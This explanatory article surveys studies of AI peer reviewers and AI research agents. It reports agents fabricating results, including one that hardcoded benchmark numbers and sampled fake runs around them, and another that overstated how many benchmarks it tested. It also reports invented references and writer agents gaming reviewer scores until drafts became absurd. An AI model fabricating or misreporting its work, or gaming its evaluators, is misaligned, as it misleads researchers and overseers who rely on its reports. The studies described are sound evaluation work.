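For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance) and then criticised and revised its own draft. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI, a sponsor, covered with donated credits.

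The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, and every paper also had its usual human reviewers. Authors, reviewers and chairs could then fill in a survey about any review, agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better than the human reviews on six of nine criteria. The table gives eight of the nine differences, which are negative where the AI reviews did worse.

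| Criterion | AI compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the reader hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Overall thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding unhelpful or wrong suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

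Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty, significance and impact. Nitpicking and excessive length were also frequent complaints. These resemble the Nature-family experts' complaints about severity and may result from thoroughness, since a model that checks everything will find many small problems and must then select the ones that matter.

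Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 responses, but only 575 came from authors rating an AI review, so those ratings cover at most 2.5% of the papers. People with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond. Some authors may also have rated human reviews lower because those reviews led to a rejection, whereas the AI reviews included no verdict. That can't be the full explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

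Li points out that authors at AAAI didn't have to answer the AI review point by point, as they would at most journals. Authors can easily forgive a list of 30 minor complaints if they are free to ignore it. The survey therefore measures how much people like AI reviews as optional extra advice, and authors might be less pleased if an editor required a reply to every point.

### When authors preferred the human review

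*How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026) surveyed scientists who had received both human and AI reviews of their manuscripts. According to Li, the scientists rated the human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. They overwhelmingly wanted to use AI to check their own work before submission, not to replace human reviewers. Staff of qed Science, a company that sells AI reviews, were involved in the survey, which makes a result in favour of human reviewers more credible.

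Journal studies also disagree. King and Worthington mention a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which the human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviews of 40 cardiology manuscripts with 77 human reviews. Two editors who didn't know which were which preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

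Differences between systems may explain some of this. A single prompt to a chatbot is a much weaker reviewer than an agent that reads the code, and models improved a lot between these studies. Differences between judges may also matter, since an author knows the paper best but has an interest in being told that it is good, while an editor is more neutral but knows it less well. Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally prefer human reviews, but this is hard to reconcile with AAAI, where authors preferred the AI reviews on most criteria.

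### Good criticisms of a false finding

Suppose an AI reviewer reads the invented paper whose new training method raises test accuracy from 71% to 74%. The reviewer writes that the paper has no error bars, uses only one dataset, doesn't say how the agent tuned the baseline, and omits an obvious comparison. An expert could mark all four criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, so the review would score 100%. But if the agent made up the 74%, the reviewer has missed the fact that makes the finding false, and the review would still score 100% because the expert grades only the criticisms it contains.

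To check for missed problems, Kim and colleagues used their data to build a benchmark that counts how many of the good human criticisms an AI reviewer also raises. GPT-5.4 (with the limit of five) raised 27% of them, although the AI grader approved of 94% of the criticisms it did raise. At AAAI, 49% of reviewers and chairs agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed.

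However, this comparison only covers problems that somebody noticed. In the Nature-family study, a second human reviewer made 26% of the first one's criticisms. If all criticisms were equally easy to find and reviewers worked independently, each person would find about a quarter of them, and three people together would find about 59%. Some criticisms are harder to find than others, so three people probably find a smaller share than that. A problem they all miss could invalidate the finding.

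The choice of papers makes it even harder to study false findings. All 82 papers in the Nature-family study were later published, so probably few had a fatal error for an AI reviewer to catch. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Only 14% of the reviewers and chairs at AAAI said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and nobody established whether those changes were for the better. The graders and survey respondents had no list of false findings, so their grades and answers can't show how many a reviewer missed. Counting those misses requires papers with known errors, which Biswas and colleagues created for a separate test of their system by planting errors in published papers.

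## Tests with planted errors

The usual way to test a reviewer on known errors is to insert an error into an apparently sound paper and see whether the reviewer's comments identify it. Another way is to use papers whose authors later admitted a mistake. Recall is the share of known errors found, and precision is the share of criticisms that point to a real error.

It is easy to get high recall by criticising everything. Take 100 invented papers of 50 paragraphs each, with one planted error per paper and no other errors:

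| Reviewer | Criticisms | Errors found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 120 | 60 | 60% | 50% |
| Exhaustive | 2,000 | 80 | 80% | 4% |
| Objects to every paragraph | 5,000 | 100 | 100% | 2% |

If a person needs ten minutes to check each criticism, the selective reviewer's list takes 20 hours to check and the exhaustive reviewer's takes 333. The difference is about 16 hours for each extra error the exhaustive reviewer finds.

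Precision is harder to measure than recall because a criticism of an unaltered passage might be either a false alarm or a real mistake that nobody had noticed.

### Four kinds of error in eight fields

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in preprints from eight fields, ranging from econometrics to genomics. There were four kinds:

- Surface errors are small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign or a wrong index.
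- Claim errors are false theoretical or empirical statements.
- Reasoning errors include circular arguments and missing cases in a proof.
- Experimental errors are flaws in design or analysis, such as reversed causality or a misinterpreted result.

One language model wrote the errors, and another removed those that looked like typos or weren't wrong. A reviewer got credit only if it quoted the altered passage and a model judged that it had explained the planted error.

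The simplest reviewer was a "zero-shot" baseline, a single prompt asking a model to review the whole paper. OpenAIReview, which comes from a University of Chicago lab and not from OpenAI, reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of its definitions, equations and claims. In coarse, several agents review different sections and an editing step merges their comments. Reviewer3 is a commercial product whose model isn't public. The other three systems can run on different models, and Nguyen and colleagues used six: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and four cheaper ones. The table gives each system's recall on 24 papers with its best model.

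| System | All errors | Experimental | Claim | Reasoning | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 47.3% |
| Zero-shot, GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 60.0% | 45.8% |
| Reviewer3 | 26.5% | 35.4% | 28.1% | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| coarse, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.7% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 40.0% | 16.0% |

The comparison puts coarse at a disadvantage because it ran only on the four cheaper models. But with the same DeepSeek model, the single prompt found 31.0% of the errors and OpenAIReview found 55.8%, so coarse would still have come last. Both coarse and Reviewer3 probably have low recall in large part because they give only their 5 to 10 highest-ranked comments, while OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 averaged 19 on another set of papers.

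The benchmark doesn't measure precision, so it can't show whether those longer lists are worth reading. Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence from a public version of OpenAIReview that they run. Users voted on 690 of its 27,587 comments, and 59% of the votes were positive. A model sorted the 283 disliked comments by likely reason, classifying 39% as false positives and 22% as correct points that the author had dismissed. Because only 2.5% of comments received votes, the true precision could be quite different.

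Surface errors were the hardest for OpenAIReview to find, which is odd because a reader can often catch one within a single equation. Some of them may not have been errors. The researchers checked 40 planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 not wrong and 5 ambiguous. The seven doubtful ones were mostly changed numbers and empirical claims. The figures in the reasoning column are also shaky, because they are all multiples of ten per cent and so may be based on as few as ten errors.

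Pooling the findings of all six models under OpenAIReview raised recall to 83.3%. If their misses had been independent, pooled recall would have exceeded 99%. The models may tend to miss the same errors, or they may have been right to ignore some of the changes. All six missed the same 17%, and the hand check found a similar share of the errors doubtful (7 of 40). Nguyen and colleagues also warn that errors written by one language model may be unusually easy for another to notice.

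### Ranking papers by the number of comments

In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues asked whether review systems make more comments on weaker papers. They paired strong and weak papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, judging quality by citations, conference decisions, reviewers' scores or a combination of these. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 did best of all the systems, making more comments on the weaker paper in 83.0% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

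These pairs were fairly easy to judge because the researchers chose papers from the extremes, such as pairing the most cited papers with rejected ones that never appeared anywhere. The papers also date from 2021 and 2022, so the models may have learned in training which ones became well known. Accuracy was 94% when reviewers' scores defined quality, but 66% when award-winning or highlighted papers were compared with rejected ones (95% interval 40% to 89%).

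A system can do well on this test without finding many errors. Reviewer3 ranked 80% of pairs correctly but found only about a quarter of the planted errors. It may be responding to general signs of quality, which would help an editor sort submissions but would be of little use for checking whether a particular result is right.

### Errors in clinical trial reports

Recall was much higher in a study of medical papers. *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, a preprint posted on medRxiv by Brian and colleagues in October 2026, extends a 2008 experiment. In that experiment, 607 human reviewers assessed three trial reports without knowing that they contained planted errors, such as faulty randomisation. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, the humans found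 27% of the errors and Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%. The weakest of the 15 models found more than half.

The models could have seen the 2008 material in training, so the researchers planted the same 14 types of error in 58 trials published in 2026, as Гоменюк (2026) explains in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*. Most of these trials were published after the models' training data ended, and the models had no internet access. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors, so memory can't explain much of its score.

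Two other Claude models graded the reviews, which could have favoured a Claude reviewer. Favouritism probably had little effect, since the models graded blind with a fixed answer key and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also scored 94%.

The human score is a weaker part of the comparison. Nobody asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and some may have stopped once they had found enough reason to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist who studies peer review, told *Science* that the comparison is somewhat unfair because a language model doesn't stop looking. The models can also apply current clinical trial guidelines, some of which weren't yet in general use in 2008. A fairer test would be to pay today's reviewers to find as many errors as they can in the 2026 reports.

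The models also raised objections in 14% to 29% of cases when the researchers hadn't altered the paper. If serious errors are rare, false alarms at these rates would outnumber correct warnings. Suppose 5 of 100 trial reports have a serious error, and a reviewer flags 96% of those and 14% of the rest. It will flag about 5 flawed reports and 13 sound ones, so only 27% of its warnings will be right. At a false alarm rate of 29%, that falls to 15%. The real share may be higher, because some of the objections to unaltered papers were probably justified. The models found problems in papers from leading journals, most often conclusions that went beyond the results.

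Ruslan Rust, who led the study, says that leaving the review of medical research to humans alone is becoming dangerous and unethical. The results make a good case for adding an AI check to human review of clinical trials, if someone has time to go through the false alarms. They may not carry over to other fields. Trial reports follow strict conventions, so a model has a clear standard to check against, and Li says that this kind of error-spotting has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences. A report can also contain an error when the study itself was sound, as Гоменюк points out. For example, the randomisation in a good trial may be badly described.

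The score was probably higher than in Nguyen and colleagues' test for other reasons too. Brian and colleagues used newer models, while Nguyen and colleagues switched off their models' extended reasoning. Fourteen standard types of mistake are also probably easier to look for than a wrong index somewhere in a mathematics paper.

### Errors that authors admitted

Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that researchers really make. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with SPOT, a benchmark of 91 real errors from 83 papers. The researchers who made these errors had acknowledged all of them, 59 in published corrections and 32 in retractions.

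OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models tested, found 21.1% of the known errors (its recall), and 6.1% of its criticisms matched a known error (its precision). The next-best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recall of 10.1%. Son and colleagues counted every criticism that wasn't on their list as wrong, which would understate precision if the papers contained other errors. After asking experts to read some of the output, they thought this was rare.

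The models were good at different things. Over four attempts, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated or manipulated images. GPT-4.1, which was otherwise weaker, found 44% of the image problems. An overall score does not show these differences, which matter when choosing reviewers for a panel.

Some of the rise from 21% in 2025 to 72% or 96% in 2026 surely reflects better models, but the errors also changed, and real ones may be harder to find. Running a current reviewer on SPOT would help separate the two effects, but the reviewer's training data may include the corrections and retraction notices. A better test would use errors that authors admitted after the model's training ended.

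SPOT has another limitation for judging research by AI agents. The benchmark contains real errors, but Son and colleagues removed those that a reader could find only by consulting other papers, datasets or code.

### Flaws in a plan, before any experiment

A reviewer can also look for flaws before anyone has run an experiment, when they are easiest to fix. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoundnessBench* with 1,099 research proposals. They had a model extract the hypothesis and experimental plan from real ICLR submissions, leaving out the results. They then labeled each proposal using the average soundness score that conference reviewers had given the paper. Papers averaging 3 or more counted as sound, those averaging 2 or less counted as unsound, and those in between were excluded.

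With an ordinary prompt, 12 language models approved on average 74.0% of the unsound proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. A stricter prompt, which told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, reduced these rates to 19.9% and 36.2%. Average balanced accuracy was 59% with the first prompt and 58% with the second, so the stricter prompt made the models reject more proposals without improving their ability to tell sound from unsound ones. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate model with the ordinary prompt (70% balanced accuracy), but it rejected every proposal with the strict one.

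These labels are human opinions, and nobody established whether the methods would have worked. The conference reviewers had also seen the full papers, including results that the models didn't have. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models' average false positive rate was still 64.8% when measured against those judgements.

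The published percentages imply that the two sets of human labels agree on only 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%. Of the 119 plans that conference reviewers had rated as sound, the researchers who saw only the plan called 50 unsound. Either the full papers resolved many of the doubts raised by the plans, or good results made the conference reviewers more generous. Either way, a model that disagrees with one set of labels isn't necessarily wrong about the method. Still, the models were too lenient by both standards, which is stronger evidence than a comparison with either set alone.

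Ho and colleagues also planted flaws in 100 of the sound proposals by giving them experiments that plainly didn't test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate for these proposals fell from 77% to 1%, but it approved 35% of the proposals that real reviewers had found unsound. They also found the model insensitive to subtler flaws. High recall on obvious planted errors could therefore greatly overstate how well a reviewer would catch the flaws that occur naturally in research.

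### Errors that leave no trace in the manuscript

Planting an error usually means changing a sentence or an equation and leaving the rest of the paper alone, so the altered passage often contradicts something nearby. In the invented paper that reports a gain from 71% to 74%, a tester might change the 74% in the abstract to 78%. A reviewer could catch this by comparing the abstract with the results table.

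An agent that fabricates the 74% will probably put the same number in the abstract, the table and the conclusion. The paper is then consistent, so even a reviewer that catches every planted contradiction would find no contradiction in it. Data leakage can be just as invisible, as it was to the manuscript-only model in Luo and colleagues' test. AI reviewers can also accept papers written to deceive, as Ananya (2026) describes in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

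A reviewer that reads only the manuscript can leave a large share of the papers it passes flawed, even if it catches most visible errors. Suppose that out of 100 agent-written papers, 20 have an error that is visible in the text, another 20 contain a fabricated result that can't be detected from the text, and 60 are sound. The reviewer finds 85% of the visible errors and never raises a false alarm. It removes 17 papers and passes 83, of which 23 are still flawed. This lowers the share of flawed papers from 40% to 28%. Finding every visible error would lower it only to 25%, because all 20 papers with fabricated results would still pass.

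## Reviewers and research agents observed at work

The share of fabricated papers in that example was invented. Measuring how often research agents actually report things that their own files contradict requires opening those files. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 117 papers.

ResearchArena is a framework that gives a general-purpose coding agent a field of computer science, short guidelines and a computer, and leaves the rest of the project to the agent. The agents tested were Claude Code (running Anthropic's Opus 4.6), Codex (running OpenAI's GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (running Moonshot AI's K2.5). Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields, from compiler optimisation to computer vision, producing 39 papers at about $9 per paper.

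Every paper then went through three checks:

1. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free online system that scores papers on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, read only the manuscript.
2. All three agents reviewed the paper with read-only access to its code, logs and result files, so that no reviewer could alter the evidence.
3. Two of the human researchers compared the manuscript with the artifacts, checked the references and read the AI reviews.

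| Papers by | Average score, manuscript only | Average score, with artifacts | Paper doesn't match artifacts | Fake or wrong references | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

The last three columns come from the human check. A paper doesn't match its artifacts if a reported number disagrees with the result files, or if the paper describes a component or setting that isn't in the code. 2 papers by Codex, 12 by Claude Code and 30 by Kimi Code had this problem, together 38% of the 117 papers. "Too little evidence" covers papers that, for example, used one small dataset or one random seed where researchers in the field would expect several.

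In one Kimi Code paper on computer vision, the code contained the benchmark results as constants and produced each "run" by sampling around them. The published numbers matched the constants almost exactly. A reader who compared the paper only with its result files would probably have found nothing wrong, because the fabrication happened in the code that wrote those files.

### Manuscript scores that barely differ

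Claude Code seemed to have caught up with human researchers when judged by its manuscripts alone. Its papers scored 5.45 on average, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR 2025. Zhang and colleagues calculated the human average by running the Stanford Agentic Reviewer on 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers, then weighting the two groups' averages by the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%.

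This means little because the reviewer gave accepted and rejected papers similar scores. Among the same 200 papers, accepted ones averaged 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. The gap in human reviewers' scores was 1.52 points (6.54 and 5.02). The automated scores vary so widely within each group that a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time. Claude Code's average has a standard error of 0.11, so it is statistically indistinguishable from either group's average.

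The comparison with the human gap of 1.52 favors the human reviewers, though, because ICLR based its decisions partly on their scores. Accepted papers would have higher human scores even if the reviewers had been guessing. A fairer comparison would use a second group of human reviewers who had no part in the decision. Their gap would almost certainly be smaller, since two NeurIPS committees often disagreed about the same paper.

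The Stanford Agentic Reviewer doesn't give a verdict, so Zhang and colleagues read all its reviews and labelled each one as "accept" or "reject" from its wording:

| Papers | Share the reviewer would accept |
|---|---|
| Human, accepted by ICLR | 76% |
| Human, rejected by ICLR | 52% |
| Claude Code | 41% |
| FARS | 22% |
| Codex | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 5% |

On the human papers, this amounts to a balanced accuracy of 62%, slightly below the 66% that The AI Scientist's reviewer achieved on other ICLR papers from the same year. Claude Code's papers had a higher average score than the rejected human papers, but the reviewer recommended fewer of them, so the average score alone makes Claude Code look better than the verdicts do.

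### Opening the artifacts

When agents with access to the artifacts did the reviewing, average scores fell by 0.85 for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. It is tempting to treat these drops as the effect of seeing the artifacts, but the reviewers and the scale changed too. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer can give a 5.3, while the three agents could use only even numbers. The agents also differed greatly in how strict they were:

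| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Claude Code's average would have fallen by about 2.5 points if Codex had been the only reviewer, and risen by almost 0.8 if Kimi Code had been. The drop of 0.85 is therefore largely due to which agents were on the panel. To isolate the effect of the artifacts, the same agents would have to review the same papers with and without them. Luo and colleagues did this with a single model and four known flaws, and their result is much better evidence that artifacts help.

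Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents differed mainly in strictness and didn't particularly favour their own papers. Codex may be an exception, because it rated its own papers a point above Claude Code's, while the other two reviewers preferred Claude Code's. But Codex's papers had far fewer mismatches, so as a reviewer it may have given more weight to honest reporting.

For one paper, the artifacts almost certainly explain the difference in scores. The paper, about training compressed models without exposing private data, received Kimi Code's highest manuscript-only score, 5.30. All three artifact-aware reviewers gave it zero, the score their guidelines reserve for trivial, wrong or fabricated work.

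A Claude Code paper about compilers shows the opposite. Claude Code wrote that it had tested 87 benchmark programs, but the artifacts support only 20. Reviewers had instructions to compare every number in the paper's tables with the result files, and mismatches were grounds for automatic rejection. The paper still averaged 5.33, one of the highest scores any Claude Code paper received. For three even-numbered scores to average 5.33, at least one must be 6 or higher, and a 6 means "revise". So at least one reviewer either missed the discrepancy or didn't apply the rule, despite having the files.

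Zhang and colleagues give only average scores for the agent reviewers, so we don't know how many of the 44 mismatched papers the reviewers caught. They have released all 351 reviews, so somebody could count. This would be a more useful test than most tests with planted errors, because agents made these errors themselves during real projects.

A paper that matches its artifacts can still have a weak finding. Codex reported its results accurately in nearly every paper, but 41% of its papers had too little evidence. It planned 5.7 experiments per paper, about half as many as Claude Code, and often described its papers as pilot studies. Zhang and colleagues think this caution partly explains its accurate reporting, since an agent that attempts less has fewer failed experiments to cover up.

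The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. All three agents ran on models that their developers have since replaced, so current fabrication rates may be quite different.

### An audit that starts before the paper

In ResearchArena, outside reviewers reviewed the paper only after it was finished, whereas *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes an open-source system in which a second model checks the work along the way. One model, the executor, runs the experiments and writes the text. The reviewer, by default a model from another company (for example, a GPT model if the executor is Claude), scores the work out of 10 and lists what needs to change. The executor makes the changes and resubmits. The process ends when the score is above 6 and the executor has dealt with every critical point, or after four rounds.

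Yang and colleagues write that this kind of conversation about the manuscript isn't enough, because an executor trying to raise its score quickly will find ways to deceive the reviewer. Users' reports and the developers' debugging had turned up "correct" answers that a model had generated, scores divided by quantities taken from the model's own predictions, and claims that no output file supported. A reviewer that only discusses the text can't detect any of these. Even an honest executor can mislead the reviewer by summarising its work, since the reviewer then judges the summary. ARIS therefore has the executor pass on only the location of the files and the purpose of the review, and the reviewer reads the files itself.

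On top of this loop, ARIS runs an audit with three stages:

1. Once the experiments are done, the reviewer reads the evaluation code and its outputs. It looks for the problems just described, for metrics that the code defines but never computes, and for claims that go beyond the datasets and seeds tested.
2. The system marks each proposed claim as supported, partially supported or invalidated, and records the relevant evidence in a ledger. If the experiment behind a claim failed the first stage, the claim can't count as fully supported until the executor has fixed the problem.
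3. After the executor has written the paper, a new reviewer session with no memory of the project compares the numbers in the text with the ledger, the raw results and the configuration files. It checks for mismatched numbers, bad arithmetic, settings that differ from those in the files, and selection of the best seed.

The audit would catch some causes of the hypothetical gain from 71% to 74% but could miss others. If the agent made up the 74%, the first stage should reveal that no output file contains it. If the agent chose the best of 20 seeds, the last stage could find the other 19, as long as the agent kept them. Yang and colleagues don't list checks for a badly tuned baseline or a leak between training and test data, although a reviewer reading the code might notice either one. A failed audit only lowers the status of the claims that depend on the failed experiment, and doesn't stop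 the project.

Yang and colleagues measured very little of this. They documented one overnight run of about eight hours on one paper. The system went through four rounds of review, ran more than 20 GPU experiments and removed claims that the evidence didn't support. The reviewer's score rose from 5.0 to 7.5, but the executor was trying to raise that score, so the increase is weak evidence that the paper improved. The removed claims are better evidence, but nobody checked how many unsupported claims remained.

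They acknowledge that the run doesn't show that a reviewer from another company is better than one from the same company. They also say their game-theory argument, that two opposing agents are harder to fool than one agent checking itself, is an analogy. An appendix proposes the missing experiment, which would use at least 12 draft papers to compare a model criticising itself, two copies of one model, and two different models in both roles, all with the same computing budget. Three people who didn't know which condition was which would rate the results, and the study would count both real problems found and false alarms. The experiment would be well worth running, since different companies' models share many of their errors and mixing them might help little.

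### High scores for an absurd draft

Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AGON*, describe another system whose AI reviewers were built on several companies' models but still gave high scores to a draft with an abstract that struck human readers as absurd from the first line. The abstract began, "In eight of the nine experiments that we conducted". The writing agent had revised the draft to please the reviewers until it no longer read like a scientific paper, a result Sun and colleagues call a "paper monster".

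They describe the problem as one of constrained optimisation. The system should look for the draft *d* with the highest review score among the drafts that read like human scientific writing, a set they call *H*:

$$d^*=\arg\max_{d\in H}S_{\text{review}}(d).$$

A loop between a writer and a reviewer raises the draft's score but doesn't keep the draft within *H*. AGON therefore adds three auditors that look for places where the draft departs from *H*, and the writer has to fix those before the next review. This would help with the prose, but it wouldn't correct a draft that had drifted from the evidence.

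Sun and colleagues also list 22 kinds of failure from three months of running AGON, with the least effort needed to fix each. A loop between a producer and a critic was enough for three of them: code that drifts away from the plan, giving up too early, and starting to write too early. Another three needed only a change to the prompt. For four the loop helped but a person also had to step in, and for 12 only a person could fix the problem. The failures that needed constant human attention included overlooking anomalous results and explaining a result by a plausible but false cause, either of which could leave a paper with a false finding and no visible fault. This is one team's classification of its own system's failures, and it doesn't include how often each occurred.

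### Reviewers that run new tests

A reviewer that doubts a result can also test it. But an agent can run many tests, and some will look significant by chance. If a hypothesis is false and an agent runs 10 independent tests of it at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Huang and colleagues introduced POPPER in 2025 to address this problem. It takes a hypothesis, works out something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true, and tests whether the data show it. It then designs another test, combining the results as it goes. To control false positives, POPPER converts each *p*-value into an *e*-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if there is no real effect. An *e*-value is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against chance. If only chance is at work, the bettor doesn't expect to make money, however many bets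 they make.

Multiplying the *e*-values gives the bettor's running total. If there is no real effect, the probability that this total ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*:

$$P\left(\max_{t}\prod_{i=1}^{t}e_i\geq\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\leq\alpha.$$

For a false positive rate of 5%, the system accepts the hypothesis once the total reaches 20. It can stop whenever it likes, which isn't true of ordinary *p*-values. One standard conversion is *e* = 1/(2√*p*). With four invented test results, it gives:

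| Test | *p*-value | *e*-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 3.54 | 31.3 |

An agent that stopped at the first significant *p*-value would have declared success after one test. Here the hypothesis needs four tests, and the unsuccessful second one counts against it.

The guarantee requires each *p*-value to be valid given the results the agent has already seen, which can fail if the agent keeps reusing the same data. It also requires the predicted observation to be a real consequence of the hypothesis, and unlikely if the hypothesis were false. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) mentions a false positive from POPPER's own case analysis in which this second condition seems to have failed. The agent found a significant association between genetic variants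 and the activity of a gene in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and took it as evidence of regulation that wasn't there, a kind of mistake that correcting for repeated testing can't prevent.

Fa and Culjak are otherwise impressed with POPPER, reporting that it validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with PhDs, in a fraction of the time. Their main reservation is that it only analyses existing databases. Such analysis can show that a claim is fragile, but it can't replace an experiment designed to tell two explanations apart.

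### An adversarial experiment for every claim

Fa and Culjak argue that everyone who uses agents to analyse data should adopt this attitude. Agents have made it very easy to produce a plausible analysis, so a plausible analysis is now weaker evidence. But agents have also made it easy to look for ways the analysis could be wrong, so researchers have less excuse for not looking. Fa and Culjak want every claim to come with a serious attempt to refute it, and they want journals to require a package that a reviewer's agent can run and try to break. They would treat a claim in an empirical science as a hypothesis until an experiment has confirmed it.

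Their own demonstration used a US health survey from 2017–2018. They told one agent to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no such link. Both had to make defensible choices about which people to include and what to adjust for, and both found what they were told to find. The effects below are changes in a standard depression score per 10 nmol/L increase in vitamin D, with the second agent's figures converted to the first's units.

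| Instruction | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

In the same units, the two agents' results conflict much less than their *p*-values suggest, although Fa and Culjak present them as conflicting conclusions. The second agent's interval includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045 and is about 2.4 times as wide as the first agent's interval. The second agent found an analysis imprecise enough that the link was no longer significant, but this did not refute the link.

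A weakness of the proposal is that critics can search for an analysis that fails to support a claim, just as authors can search for one that supports it. The second agent did what an adversarial reviewer would do, and a careless reader would conclude that it had refuted the claim about vitamin D. A fair standard would have to specify in advance what counts as a refutation, such as an interval that excludes the claimed effect. By that standard, the claim has not been refuted, at least as a claim about correlation.

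In machine learning, a reviewer's agent can run the fresh test described earlier as an adversarial experiment by retraining both methods. For the gain from 71% to 74%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds, five new runs of each method would estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.95 points, so a true gain of three points would usually be distinguishable from noise. Trying several learning rates for the baseline brings the total to perhaps a few dozen training runs, which takes little compute for a small model but is infeasible for a very large one.

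### What research agents do with criticism

Reviewers' criticism improves research only if the agent that receives it responds sensibly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed how agents responded to criticism in what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question from a good paper that wasn't yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. They then asked the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, to grade the agent's paper as if they were reviewing for a conference.

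They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was built for. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate GPU budget.

One reviewer was a separate copy of the model that could see only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also submit drafts to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, to a similar tool from Carnegie Mellon University, and to a paid service called refine.ink.

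The agents handled all the engineering, including a literature review and hundreds of experiments. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tabular data paper 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data, to conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments, and to the writing, which the grader of the personas paper called "dense and heavily hedged".

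The AI reviews had raised many of the same objections. The human grader of the personas paper complained that the traits the agent studied looked hand-picked, and the agent's own reviewer had used the same word. In the other project, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. The human grader called this a huge leap, and the AI reviewer had also pointed out that six failed attempts don't establish that no signal would work.

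Over fifteen rounds of revision, the two agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until the papers were accurate but uninteresting. Neither tried a new approach, although they had the time. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tabular data had rejected all six of its ideas within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

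Kirgis and colleagues think the agents' main difficulty was deciding which criticisms mattered. The reviews listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, much as the AI reviews at AAAI did. The agents gave all the objections similar weight, whereas a human author can usually recognise a fatal one.

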